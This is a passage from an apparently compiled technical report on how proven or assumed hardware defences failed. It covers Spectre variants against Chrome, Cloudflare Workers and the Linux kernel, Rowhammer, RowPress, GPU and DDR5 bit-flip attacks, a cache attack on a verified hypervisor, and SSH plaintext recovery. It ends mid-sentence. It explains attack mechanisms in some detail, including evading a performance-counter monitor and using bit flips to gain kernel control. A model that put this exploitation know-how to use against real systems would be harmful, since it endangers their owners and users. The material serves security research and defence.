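The finding applies only to reading data within one address space. The processor discards what a transient instruction writes, so an attacker cannot use transient instructions to change data. A memory-safe language still prevents a buffer overflow from corrupting memory, but on this hardware it can't stop hostile code from reading secrets in the same process.

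Google therefore changed Chrome's security model to rely on processes. The operating system gives each process its own address space, and Chrome puts different websites in different processes. A hostile page can still use Spectre to read its whole address space, but that space no longer contains another site's passwords. This separation uses more memory and increases start-up time, and other browser developers have been slower to adopt it. In September 2026, *Branch Target Reuse*, from VUSec, the systems security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, noted that Firefox had still not fully deployed it.

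### A cloud service that kept everyone in one process

Cloudflare made the opposite choice for Workers, its service that runs customers' scripts close to their users. Workers puts thousands of customers in one process and relies on V8 to keep them apart, because starting a process for each script would be too slow. To defend against Spectre, Cloudflare's engineers froze the clock while a script was computing and prohibited multiple threads and shared memory. They also added a monitor that watched the processor's performance counters for suspicious patterns and moved suspicious scripts into their own processes.

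An earlier attack by Martin Schwarzl and others had leaked only 120 bits per hour, and the monitor's designers counted on attacks being that slow. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues reached 12 bits per second on the production system, 360 times as fast. Leaking a 256-bit key at that rate would take about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours.

Schwarzl and colleagues built a clock by sending messages to another program, which noted when each one arrived. On a busy system, the clock's readings vary by half a millisecond to a few milliseconds, while a cache hit and a cache miss differ by nanoseconds. To make the difference large enough to measure, the attack used the cache's rule for choosing which line to replace, so that one leaked bit caused a long series of misses. This produced a difference of about 0.4 milliseconds before some interruption disturbed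 the cache. They then repeated the procedure so that the differences added up. A disturbed round added the same time whether the bit was 0 or 1, so it slowed the attack without corrupting the result.

The monitor failed for two reasons. It isolated a script only after the script had finished, and the researchers used a type of script that they could keep running for more than 20 hours. It also measured suspicious events relative to another count, and the constant messages to the clock raised that count, which lowered the ratio.

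The attack read a known block of memory with 99.16% accuracy, and was about as accurate when the researchers used it to take a login token from another script. Both scripts were their own, so they accessed no customer's data. The attacker's script had to run in the same process as the victim's, but this was easy to arrange because Cloudflare ran one such process per machine and the attacker could start the victim's script with a web request. The 99.16% figure is a best case, because the researchers ran the tests at night on one chosen machine with its processor 10–25% busy, and the attack succeeded less often under heavier load.

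Schwarzl works at Cloudflare, which had helped with the tests and found no sign that anyone had used the attack. According to Cloudflare (2026), the reassessment was in 2024 and 2025, before publication this August. The company improved the monitor and turned on a V8 feature that replaces full memory addresses with offsets into a limited region. It also began labelling each script's memory with a hardware protection key. Only about 12 keys were available for thousands of scripts, so assigning them at random would stop roughly 92% of attempts to read another script's memory. Cloudflare therefore arranged the scripts so that nearby ones never share a key. The defence now depends on the AMD processors in Cloudflare's servers checking a permission before they hand over data, which Intel's chips failed to do in Meltdown.

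The attack is a variant of Spectre. The V8 team had said in 2019 that language isolation could not protect secrets on processors vulnerable to Spectre, and that making clocks less precise would not fix this. Cloudflare had wrongly assumed that the attack would stay too slow to matter.

### Cleaning the predictor, and dirtying it again

Separate processes do less against variant 2, where the attacker trains a predictor that the victim also uses. The usual target is the operating system's kernel, which can read everyone's memory. Most defences clear the predictor or separate the kernel's predictions from those of ordinary programs. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, trace how attackers got past one after another:

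| Defence | What it does | Attack that got past it |
|---|---|---|
| retpoline | Turns indirect jumps into function returns, and overwrites the prediction for each return first | Retbleed |
| jmp2ret (AMD) | Sends all the kernel's returns through one place, and cleans the prediction for that place on entering the kernel | Inception |
| eIBRS (Intel) | Separates the kernel's predictions from those that ordinary programs have trained | Branch History Injection |

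Intel then began clearing or isolating the record of recent branches whenever the kernel starts to run. VUSec's *Training Solo* showed that even perfect separation is not enough, because an attacker can get the kernel to mistrain its own predictor. In 2025, *Branch Privilege Injection* exploited a slight delay in how Intel's predictors update. An ordinary program could plant a prediction that the processor recorded as the kernel's, and read kernel memory at 5.6 KiB per second. Another attack that year, VMScape, let a virtual machine read memory from a process on its host at 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2025). That was enough to expose disk encryption keys.

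Trujillo and Yan, at MIT, presented TONTOU ("Time-of-Neutralization to Time-of-Use") in August 2026. They noticed that nearly all of these defences assume an attacker can't interfere between cleaning the predictor and using it. There is always a gap between the two because they are separate events.

The gap can be as short as two instructions. AMD's newer defence, saferet, protects function returns. The processor uses a small stack of recent calls to predict where a return will go, and saferet makes a harmless call just before every return so that the top entry is safe. After that call, the processor only has to adjust the stack pointer and run the return itself. But Linux lets any program set a timer, and when the timer expires, the processor interrupts whatever it is doing, including the kernel's work. Trujillo and Yan timed interrupts to land after the harmless call but before the return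 had run. They also pushed the two instructions out of the cache, which slowed them down and made the gap easier to hit.

The attacker can't choose the entries that an interrupt alone would put on the stack, so the attack also used Inception, which makes an AMD processor briefly act on call instructions that aren't there. While the kernel handled the interrupt, these phantom calls filled the stack with an address the attacker had chosen. When the kernel resumed its earlier work, its return transiently jumped to that address.

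On an AMD Zen 2 machine with the latest defences, this attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. The attacker needed only an ordinary account that could run programs. The attacker first had to find where the kernel was in memory, which took about nine minutes and worked in all ten attempts. Searching for the file with the root password's hash took 18 minutes on average and succeeded in five of ten attempts.

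The evidence that other chips are vulnerable is weaker. On two Intel processors, the researchers caused wrong predictions in well under 1% of tries, using a test module that they had added to the kernel and a deliberately widened gap. They did not read secrets from an unmodified Intel system. On AMD's Zen 4, the same method caused no wrong predictions.

AMD has released a patch, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) relates the behaviour to attacks that Intel's existing guidance covers and announces no further measures. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance doesn't mention interrupts, and that Linux's default defences don't stop these attacks. The obvious repair, cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt, might help the attacker on older Intel chips, because the attack there needs the same branch history each time and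 cleaning would make the history more uniform.

Trujillo and Yan call TONTOU a class of attacks that includes Inception and parts of Training Solo. This grouping is useful for describing how defences fail, since one mistaken assumption undermined several products at once. By the definition used here, though, TONTOU is a variant of Spectre, because it evades defences against a weakness that has been publicly known since 2018.

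### Predictions that outlive the code

Branch Target Reuse, which VUSec published a month later, exploits programs that generate machine code as they run. Browsers do this to speed up JavaScript, and the Linux kernel does it for small filter programs that users can install. The system deletes such code when it is no longer needed and may put new code at the same address. The processor makes sure it runs the new instructions, but its predictor may still hold the old destination.

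An attacker can therefore train the predictor on one piece of code, have the system replace that code, and make the processor jump transiently to the old entry point, which may now fall in the middle of an instruction. Instructions on Intel and AMD processors vary in length, so the same bytes can decode to different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. VUSec hid a gadget inside the numerical constants of a harmless-looking filter, and the processor read those constants as instructions when it started from the old entry point.

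On recent Intel processors, the exploit read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes per second. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that it worked on Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration and recovered the root password's hash in three to five minutes. This speed is enough because the attacker can use the kernel's records to find the hash instead of copying all of memory. The 2026 attacks on the kernel are roughly a thousand times slower than Branch Privilege Injection, but that is weak evidence of whether the defences are improving, because the exploits ran on different chips and used different methods.

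VUSec had less success with Firefox and GraalVM. In Firefox, the group showed that old predictions survived and estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but did not build a complete attack. GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, has a sandbox that adjusts every memory access to stay within bounds even on a wrong path. A transient jump can skip this adjustment by landing just after it, but in VUSec's experiments GraalVM's own background activity erased the predictions before they could be used.

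VUSec describes the attack as a new form of Spectre variant 2, so this report also treats it as a variant. The hardware makers replied that their processors already have an instruction for clearing the predictor and that software should use it. Linux now clears the predictor on every core when a filter reuses memory that an older filter has run from, and Oracle has deployed its own defence.

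## How Rowhammer changes memory without writing to it

Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read memory but not change it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads its own data, and bits flip in memory that belongs to another program or to the kernel. The program never attempts a forbidden write, so the processor detects no violation.

Rowhammer arises from the physical design of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main memory of nearly all computers. Each DRAM cell has a capacitor, which stores one bit as electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch. The cells form a grid. A wire called a wordline runs along each row and turns on all the row's switches at once, and a wire called a bitline runs down each column and carries the charge out. To read even one byte, the chip must open the whole row and copy it into a buffer. Engineers call this an activation. Each bank,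 a section of the chip with its own buffer, can have only one row open at a time.

Capacitors leak, so the memory controller refreshes each row, usually every 64 milliseconds, to restore its charge. Opening and closing a row makes cells in neighboring rows leak slightly faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a cell loses so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value.

*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the 2014 experiments that made this effect public. The researchers tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and caused errors in 110, including every module from 2012 and 2013. In the worst cases, 139,000 activations of one row flipped a bit in its neighbour. The researchers could activate a row every 55 nanoseconds, or about 1.16 million times between refreshes.

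An ordinary program could also flip bits. Kim and colleagues wrote a short loop that read two addresses in different rows of the same bank and removed both from the cache each time, so that the next read had to go to DRAM. On one Intel Haswell machine, the loop flipped more than 22,000 bits. A control loop that read a single address kept its row open the whole time and flipped none, so they concluded that the flips came from opening and closing the row rather than from reading it.

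More than 70% of the faulty cells failed in all ten repetitions of a test. This consistency helps an attacker, who can first look for a weak cell in a useful location and later put valuable data there.

According to *Retrospective* (2023), the group began this work in the summer of 2012, after similar errors turned up in flash memory. The industry already knew something about the problem. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) pointed out that a new standard for low-power memory included two countermeasures but didn't mention Rowhammer by name. They suspected manufacturers had considered Rowhammer only a reliability problem.

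### A type-safety proof and a light bulb

More than ten years earlier, researchers had shown what an attacker could do with a flipped bit. Java runs untrusted programs in the same address space as trusted code and relies on type checking to contain them. A type specifies what a piece of memory holds, such as a number or a pointer (an address) to a particular kind of object. Logicians had proved Java's type system sound, partly with machine-checked proofs, so a program that passes the checker should never be able to use a number as a pointer.

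In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003), Govindavajhala and Appel observed that proofs of type safety all assume the computer faithfully executes its instruction set. They wrote a Java program that passes the type checker and then waits for a memory error to break that assumption.

The program defines two kinds of object, A and B, which have the same size and differ in only two slots:

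| Slot | In an A object | In a B object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | pointer to a B | pointer to an A |
| 6 | number | pointer to an A |
| All others | pointer to an A | pointer to an A |

The program creates one A object, at address x, and fills the rest of its memory with B objects. Every slot that should point to an A contains x. The program then checks these slots repeatedly until one of them no longer contains x.

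Suppose one bit has flipped in such a slot. The program copies the damaged pointer into a variable r of type "pointer to an A". Now r contains x with one bit changed, and because B objects fill the memory, that address is probably the start of a B. The program reads slot 3 through r. According to the type rules, slot 3 of an A holds a pointer to a B, so the program may store the result in a variable q of type "pointer to a B". But the object is really a B, and its slot 3 contains x.

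The program now has an ordinary variable p, which points to an A, and a variable q, which is supposed to point to a B. Both contain the address x. The program treats slot 6 of the object at x as a number when it uses p and as a pointer when it uses q. It can therefore write any number through p, read it back through q as an address, and use that address to change memory anywhere in the process. It can then take over the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. Every line has passed the type checker, and the soundness theorem still holds for the machine model it was proved for.

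Most single-bit errors are good enough. In the test on IBM's virtual machine, each pointer had 32 bits and each object took up about 1,024 bytes. A flip in any of 18 of the higher bits led to another object. A flip in any of the next 8 led to a different place in or near the same object, where almost every slot also contained x. Only the top four bits, which led outside the program's memory, and the bottom two, which produced an invalid address, were useless. That left 26 exploitable bits per pointer. The program had created 422,066 objects with 249 pointers each in an address space of 467 megabytes, so the fraction of single-bit errors it could exploit was

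(422,066 × 249 × 26) / (8 × 467 × 2^20) ≈ 0.70

The top line counts exploitable bits and the bottom line counts all the bits in the address space.

Govindavajhala and Appel then had software flip random bits anywhere in the physical memory of a smaller machine, including parts the Java program didn't occupy. Their formula predicted success in 32% of trials, and the program took control in 998 of 3,032, or 33%. Finally, they opened a PC and shone a 50-watt spotlight bulb on the memory chips. Between 80 and 100 °C the chips began to make isolated errors, and a successful attack took about a minute. They had predicted a 71% chance of exploiting an error before the machine crashed, and the success rate over about 15 attempts roughly matched that.

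An attacker who couldn't get near the machine had to wait for a cosmic ray, which the researchers expected to take several months on a desktop computer. They suggested hiding the program in software that many people run. They added that it should avoid the cache and access DRAM often, because the chips were most susceptible while data moved in and out. This comes close to describing Rowhammer, although they were thinking of cosmic rays.

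A published attack had already shown before 2014 that memory doesn't always keep its value. Rowhammer showed that a program can cause this failure by itself. Defenders had better reasons to rule that out than to assume memory never fails, since cosmic rays strike at random and heating memory with a lamp requires physical access to the machine.

### From an ordinary account to the whole machine

Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien turned Rowhammer into two working attacks in 2015. The first was on Native Client, a Google sandbox that checks a program's machine code before running it. Like Java, the sandbox depended on the code not changing after the check. A flipped bit could turn a safe jump into a jump to an address of the attacker's choice, and the attack could use 13% of the possible flips in the instructions it targeted. Google responded by banning the instruction that removes data from the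 cache. Seaborn and Dullien warned that ordinary memory accesses might be enough to flip bits without it, perhaps even from JavaScript on a web page. Kim and colleagues report that another team demonstrated an attack from JavaScript that same year.

The second attack defeated the memory protection that the processor enforces. The kernel keeps page tables, which record the physical page of memory behind each address a program uses. Programs can't write to these tables. The attacker's program mapped the same file into its address space thousands of times, which made the kernel fill most of memory with page tables for that program. It then hammered the rows around one of these tables. If a bit flipped in a page number stored there, the corresponding address now led to a different physical page, which was probably another of the program's page tables. The program could then edit that table like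 ordinary data and give itself access to all of physical memory.

Seaborn and Dullien found bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They cautioned that the sample was too small to be representative, and that a machine without flips in their test might still be vulnerable. They found none in the desktops they tried, possibly because those machines had memory that corrected errors.

A verified kernel such as seL4 would be vulnerable to the same attack, because it also relies on page tables to keep programs apart.

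### Refresh faster, refresh selectively or correct the errors

The simplest defence is to refresh all of memory more often. Kim and colleagues saw no errors when they refreshed every 8 milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 145,000 activations. Some manufacturers seem to have increased the refresh rate by a smaller amount. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in under five minutes, but after an update to its start-up software they needed almost 40. They guessed that the update had raised the refresh rate.

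This defence assumes that the number of activations needed to flip a bit stays high. Qureshi and Qazi (2024) report in *MOAT* that the minimum fell from 139,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, because smaller cells are easier to disturb. An attacker can now make 4,800 activations in a quarter of a millisecond. By their timings for DDR5, the current generation of memory, a chip needs more than 3 milliseconds to refresh every row once.

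Kim and colleagues preferred a random method called PARA. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during N activations is

(1 − p/2)^N

For p = 0.001, this is about 6 × 10^−31 when N = 139,000, but 9% when N = 4,800. At that value of p, the method slowed programs by only 0.2%. A designer can raise p, but has to know how sensitive the chips are.

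Memory makers used targeted row refresh (TRR), in which the chip tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours. DDR4 chips could track between 1 and 30 rows, so TRR relied on attackers hammering only a few rows or not knowing how the tracker selected rows to track. The TRRespass attack hammered more rows than the tracker could hold, and Blacksmith used decoy rows to make it lose track of the important ones. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* concludes that an analyst who understands how a tracker works can design memory accesses that get past it.

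DDR5 resisted these attacks for several years. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the chips to find out why. The new trackers had far fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack had to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, which earlier methods failed to do. Their attack detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 devices they tested, and an exploit built on it gained full control of a standard DDR5 system in as little as 109 seconds.

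That system had an AMD Zen processor and memory from SK Hynix, one of the three big manufacturers. The vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), lists SK Hynix modules made from January 2021 to December 2024 as affected. Phoenix is therefore strong evidence against SK Hynix's trackers, but weaker evidence about those of other manufacturers. Google, which took part in the research, was still investigating other hardware.

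The DDR5 chips also corrected some errors internally. Error-correcting codes (ECC) store extra bits with the data, typically 8 for every 64, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. If errors are rare and random, three in the same word are extremely unlikely. Govindavajhala and Appel had recommended ECC in 2003, combined with software that reacts to a sudden rise in errors, but they warned that engineers had designed these codes for natural faults, not for a coordinated attack.

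Rowhammer errors recur in the same cells rather than at random, and Kim and colleagues found up to four in a single cache line. Naseredini, Berger and colleagues (2022) criticize engineers for long using the term "ECC memory" without stating which errors they expected. The guarantee of a code designed this way does not account for an attacker. The Phoenix team at ETH Zürich, quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), said it had "proved that on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer".

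### Rowhammer on a graphics card

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, which Rowhammer researchers long ignored. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar) was the first attack to flip bits there, and the flips could make machine-learning models less accurate. A follow-up attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gained control of the whole computer.

The researchers started with the idea from 2015, flipping a bit in a page table so that a program gains access to its own page tables. NVIDIA's driver at first stores the GPU's page tables away from users' data, where an attacker can't hammer the rows beside them, but the researchers found that it places new tables among ordinary data once the first region is full. To aim the fault attack, they used a side channel to detect when this happened. They timed memory allocations, because creating a new region in a nearly full GPU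 pushed other data out and caused a delay.

With access to all the GPU's memory, they could read other programs' secrets. They recovered private keys for ML-KEM in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, although each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. They also changed one branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% without changing the models' stored weights.

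The last step was to extend the attack from the GPU to the main processor. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can use, blocked the GPU from most of it. But the GPU could still write to buffers that it shared with its driver, and the driver trusted their contents. The researchers falsified the length of a message, which made the driver copy data past the end of a buffer inside the kernel, and they used this ordinary buffer overflow to obtain administrator rights. A length check in the driver would have blocked this route, so bug-class elimination can still limit the damage after the hardware has failed.

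Accounts of this work differ because several teams published similar attacks in spring 2026. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that Andrew Kwong, a co-author of one of them, GDDRHammer, also claimed "complete compromise of the machine". GDDRHammer needs the IOMMU to be off, the default BIOS setting, while GPUBreach works with it on.

For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues produced real bit flips only on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, and only with ECC turned off. They also tested the step from GPU to main processor on two other models, but had to simulate the flips. Turning ECC on slows such a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. They found two cloud providers that left it off by default. They expect ECC to make the attack harder but not impossible, since other researchers have defeated ECC on three generations of ordinary memory.

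### Other ways to disturb a cell

Trackers, PARA and faster refresh all assume that activations do the damage, and so that a row which opens only a few times is harmless. Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RowPress*, tested what happens when a row simply stays open. They used 164 DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers, and at 80 °C they found:

| Time the row stays open per activation | Activations needed to flip a bit |
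|---|---|
| 36 nanoseconds (ordinary Rowhammer) | baseline |
| 7.8 microseconds | 17.6 times fewer on average |
| 70.2 microseconds | 159 times fewer on average |
| 30 milliseconds | one, in extreme cases |

The single activation is a laboratory result, because the DDR4 standard does not let a controller keep a row open for longer than 70.2 microseconds. The middle rows are more worrying, because a program can make the controller hold a row open by reading many different parts of it in succession. Yağlıkçı and colleagues ran such a program on an ordinary computer whose memory had Rowhammer protection, and it flipped bits when a conventional Rowhammer program did not.

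RowPress also affects different cells from Rowhammer. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells that failed under RowPress also failed under Rowhammer, so mapping a chip's weak cells by hammering would miss nearly all the cells vulnerable to RowPress. In the 2014 control experiment, keeping a row open flipped no bits, which probably made the activation count look like the only thing that mattered. Some manufacturers already knew about the effect of keeping a row open, which Micron had described in two patents as "RAS Clobber".

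RowPress is a variant of Rowhammer, since researchers had known since 2014 that a program could flip bits without writing to them. But it invalidated the calculations behind defences that considered only how often a row opens. Yağlıkçı and colleagues fixed this with fairly little loss of performance by limiting how long a row may stay open and making two existing defences act after fewer activations. In one of them, PARA, the extra slowdown averaged 3.6%.

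Even after that repair, the defences protect only nearby rows. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) showed that opening a row can also disturb cells far away, because it changes the voltage on bitlines that connect to cells in many other rows. In their tests, one row affected cells in as many as 3,072 rows, so refreshing a few neighbours would leave the rest unprotected.

This is mainly a concern for future chips. Yüksel and colleagues tested 216 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a type of stacked memory, and nearly all the flips took longer than the normal 64-millisecond interval between refreshes. In one module, however, several cells flipped after 63.6 milliseconds. Newer chips failed up to five times sooner than older ones. The researchers estimate that refreshing everything often enough to prevent this in future chips would reduce the memory system's throughput by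 42%, so they propose refreshing only the rows at risk.

### Counting every activation

The most thorough defence against Rowhammer itself is per-row activation counting (PRAC). JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, has added it to DDR5 as an option. Every row has its own counter, so an attacker can't overwhelm the tracker with too many rows. When a counter gets too high, the chip sends an alert, and the memory controller must pause to give the chip time to refresh the neighbouring rows. Google, which helped to define the standard, said that current DDR5 systems did not yet support PRAC.

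JEDEC specified the counters and the alert but left manufacturers to decide which rows to refresh and when. Qureshi and Qazi showed how much those decisions matter by examining Panopticon, the Microsoft design that inspired the standard. When a row reached its limit, Panopticon put it in a queue that held eight rows and handled them in order of arrival, without counting further activations. An attacker could fill the queue and keep hammering the last row in it. In a version designed for a limit of 128, that row received 1,152 activations before the chip protected its neighbours. *QPRAC* (2025) proposes a queue that orders rows by priority instead.

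Qureshi and Qazi's own design, MOAT, which they called "provably secure", tracks only one row per bank for routine refreshes and sends an alert if any row reaches a second, higher limit. They calculated that setting this limit to 64 protects chips whose cells can withstand 99 activations. The margin is needed because the standard lets the controller continue briefly after an alert, which gives an attacker time for more activations. The average slowdown was 0.28%.

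In their security model, the attacker may access any address and knows exactly how the defence works. An attack succeeds if any row receives more activations than the threshold without a refresh or other protective action in between. They exclude RowPress, arguing that circuit-level techniques can deal with it.

In *AutoPRAC* (June 2026), Qu and Saileshwar reported a flaw in MOAT. They described several such designs as state machines and used a model checker, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. It found that MOAT's method of resetting its counters let up to 34 activations above the threshold go undetected. Until then, researchers had tested these defences with attack patterns devised by hand. The search covers only models of limited size, so finding no flaw is weaker evidence than finding one.

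This flaw lay inside MOAT's security model, which included everything the attack needed: rows, counters, resets and an attacker who chooses the order of accesses. The claim of provable security was false for the design as published, and anyone with enough patience or a good enough search program could have discovered this without testing a memory chip. The overshoot is also small compared with Panopticon's, and a wider safety margin might be enough to cover it.

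A model checker working on the same description could never have found RowPress. The description counts activations but not how long a row stays open, so a row that opens only a few times always looks safe. Finding RowPress required measuring real chips. So did finding ColumnDisturb, because a model that records danger only to neighbouring rows cannot represent damage 1,000 rows away.

A proof that every row is refreshed in time doesn't cover secrecy either. When a counter triggers an alert, every program using that memory has to wait, and the delay reveals how often a program has activated a row. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes covert and side channels built on these delays, with AES table lookups as a target. Its proposed remedy, TPRAC, makes the chip perform protective refreshes at times that don't depend on any program's activity.

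## Verified systems and protocols that were attacked through their assumptions

The flaw in MOAT was an error inside its security model. Researchers have also broken systems whose theorems still hold, by exploiting something the security model left out. They have done this to a verified hypervisor, a provably secure design for SSH and commercial quantum cryptography.

### A hypervisor that checked one value and used another

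A hypervisor runs several operating systems on one computer and keeps them apart. A Stockholm research group had verified one for ARMv7 processors, proving that a guest operating system could not reach memory outside its own share, but their model of the processor had no caches. In *Cache Storage Channels* (2016), Guanciale, Dam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proof, took over that hypervisor from one of its guests.

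A verification model that leaves out the cache can miss attacks on the integrity of data as well as its secrecy, because on ARMv7 a program can make cached copies differ from main memory. Each page-table entry sets whether the processor may cache that page, and a guest can map one physical page at two addresses, one cached and one uncached. Arm tells programmers not to do this. If they do, the processor may go straight to main memory whenever a program uses the uncached address, ignoring any cached copy.

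Suppose 0 is a harmless value and 1 is a forbidden one. The attack goes like this:

| Step | Copy in cache | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes 0 through the uncached address | none | 0 |
| A read through the cached address loads a copy | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker writes 1 through the uncached address, then gives up the page | 0 | 1 |
| The victim reads the cached address and approves the value | 0 | 1 |
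| The cache drops its copy to make room for other data | none | 1 |
| The victim reads the address again and uses the value | 1 | 1 |

A cache writes a line back to memory only if the line is "dirty", meaning a program has changed it in the cache. No program changed this line, so the cache discards its 0, and the 1 stays in memory. The attacker doesn't have to run at the same time as the victim, or even keep access to the page.

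Guests of this hypervisor prepared their own page tables, which the hypervisor made read-only, checked and then activated. On a BeagleBoard, a single-board computer, the researchers' Linux guest left a harmless page table in the cache and a malicious one in memory. The hypervisor approved the harmless version, but the processor used the malicious one, which gave the guest complete control.

The same trick also leaks secrets. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the researchers attacked an AES encryption service running in TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors. They put a 0 in the cache and a 1 in memory for the same address, asked the service to encrypt something, and read the address again through the cache. They got 0 if their line was still there, and 1 if the service had pushed it out by using a table entry in the same cache set. This is Prime+Probe without a clock, and it recovered the full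 128-bit key after 850 encryptions. Because it is a storage channel, coarser clocks wouldn't have helped, and neither would a proof that sets aside only timing channels.

The hypervisor can protect integrity by flushing the caches before it checks a page, but Guanciale and colleagues measured an 8x overhead for this. Evicting only the relevant lines had a 0.2x overhead, and forbidding uncached aliases had a 0.15x overhead. General defences for AES also had high overheads, such as 5x for making its memory accesses independent of secrets.

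When they presented the attack, the researchers listed repairing the proof as ongoing work. Nemati, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Verification of Integrity-Preserving Countermeasures Against Cache Storage Side-Channels*, published the repair for integrity. They used two models of the processor, one with caches and one without, and a condition called coherence. A region of memory is coherent if, for every address a in it that has a copy in the cache,

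cached(a) ≠ memory(a) ⟹ the cached copy of a is dirty

In coherent memory, if a cached value differs from the one in main memory, the cached value is newer, and the cache will write it back before dropping it. A program that reads through the cache therefore gets the same value before and after an eviction, as it would on a machine without caches. The attack depends on a cached copy that is out of date but clean (not marked as modified), which coherence rules out.

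The researchers still had to prove that the hypervisor's critical memory always stays coherent. Guests can't disturb memory they have no permission to write. When a guest hands over a page, the hypervisor either evicts the old copies before checking the page or relies on a rule that guests may only map such pages as cached. Once the researchers had proved coherence, they could carry most of the old proof over to the machine with caches. The new theorem still assumes that eviction works as Arm describes, and it doesn't cover the AES leak. In 2016, two years before Spectre, the group had also listed branch prediction as something still to examine.

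### What the SSH proof left out about the receiver

SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (2004), Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that the encryption scheme in the SSH standard was insecure in theory, and that any one of several small changes would make it provably secure. Their proofs covered the modified versions rather than the one most people used, but the analysis still seemed to support SSH's basic design.

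Their theorem concerns an attacker who can submit altered ciphertexts and see how the receiver reacts. Even then, the attacker should be unable to tell which of two chosen messages the sender encrypted. In the model, the receiver takes one complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol, ⊥.

A real SSH receiver gets a stream of bytes without marked packet boundaries. The model omits the packet's length field, which takes up the first 32 bits and is encrypted. The receiver has to decrypt the first block, read the length, and wait for that much data before it can check the authentication code that would expose tampering.

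In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used this to recover plaintext. SSH by default encrypted data in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, where the receiver computes each plaintext block as

pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(cᵢ)

Here D is decryption with the secret key, cᵢ is the current ciphertext block, cᵢ₋₁ is the one before it and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The attacker copies an interesting block c* from earlier traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. If c′ was the block before c* originally and cₙ is the last block the server received, the server now computes p′ = cₙ ⊕ D(c*). The original plaintext was p* = c′ ⊕ D(c*), so

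p* = c′ ⊕ cₙ ⊕ p′

The attacker has seen c′ and cₙ on the network, so every bit they learn of p′ gives them a bit of p*. The server treats the first 32 bits of p′ as a length. The attacker sends random data one block at a time until the server reports a bad authentication code. The amount sent reveals the length, which gives the attacker 32 bits of the secret plaintext p*.

OpenSSH, the dominant implementation, made the attack harder by rejecting implausible lengths. A random value had to lie between 5 and 2^18, which happens about once in 2^14 attempts, and then had to fit a whole number of blocks, which lowered the odds of passing both checks to about 1 in 2^18. But the server sent an error message if the first check failed and silently closed the connection if the second did, so an attacker who passed only the first check still learned 14 bits. Removing both checks would have been worse,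 because the attack would then always succeed, although the attacker would have to send about 2^27 blocks on average.

Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack is useful mainly against software that reconnects automatically and sends the same secret, such as a password, in the same place each time. An attacker who picks the right moments needs at most 2^14 + 2^4, or 16,400, connections to get 32 bits. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had. They tested the rest of the attack on a server they had patched so that the first check passed about a quarter of the time.

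SSH-$NPC, one of the provably secure variants of SSH, starts every packet with a fresh random block that it sends unencrypted. Albrecht and colleagues described how an attacker could choose that block and distinguish two messages every time, if someone added the variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way. The attack is a fairly weak practical threat, but it seriously undermines the proof because the theorem says an attacker can't distinguish the messages.

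OpenSSH's first patch made the two length errors look alike, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Version 5.2 then made counter mode the preferred option. In this mode, the receiver combines each block with a key stream that depends on the block's position, so a block moved to a new position decrypts to something unrelated to its original content. Bellare and colleagues had proved counter mode secure as well, but in the same faulty model, so its resistance to this attack was partly luck. Paterson and Watson (2010) gave a better proof in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, using a model where data arrives in pieces and errors can differ. They wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the older analysis.

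OpenSSH also kept CBC mode, with an extra countermeasure. Albrecht, Degabriele, Hansen and Paterson bypassed this countermeasure too, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), and found about 20,000 servers vulnerable to the new attack.

### Blinding a quantum detector

Quantum key distribution lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by exchanging single photons. In the best-known protocol, BB84, Alice encodes each bit in one of two ways, called bases. Bob picks a basis at random for each photon. If he picks the one Alice used, he gets her bit. Otherwise, his result is random. They then publicly compare bases and keep only the bits for which their bases matched.

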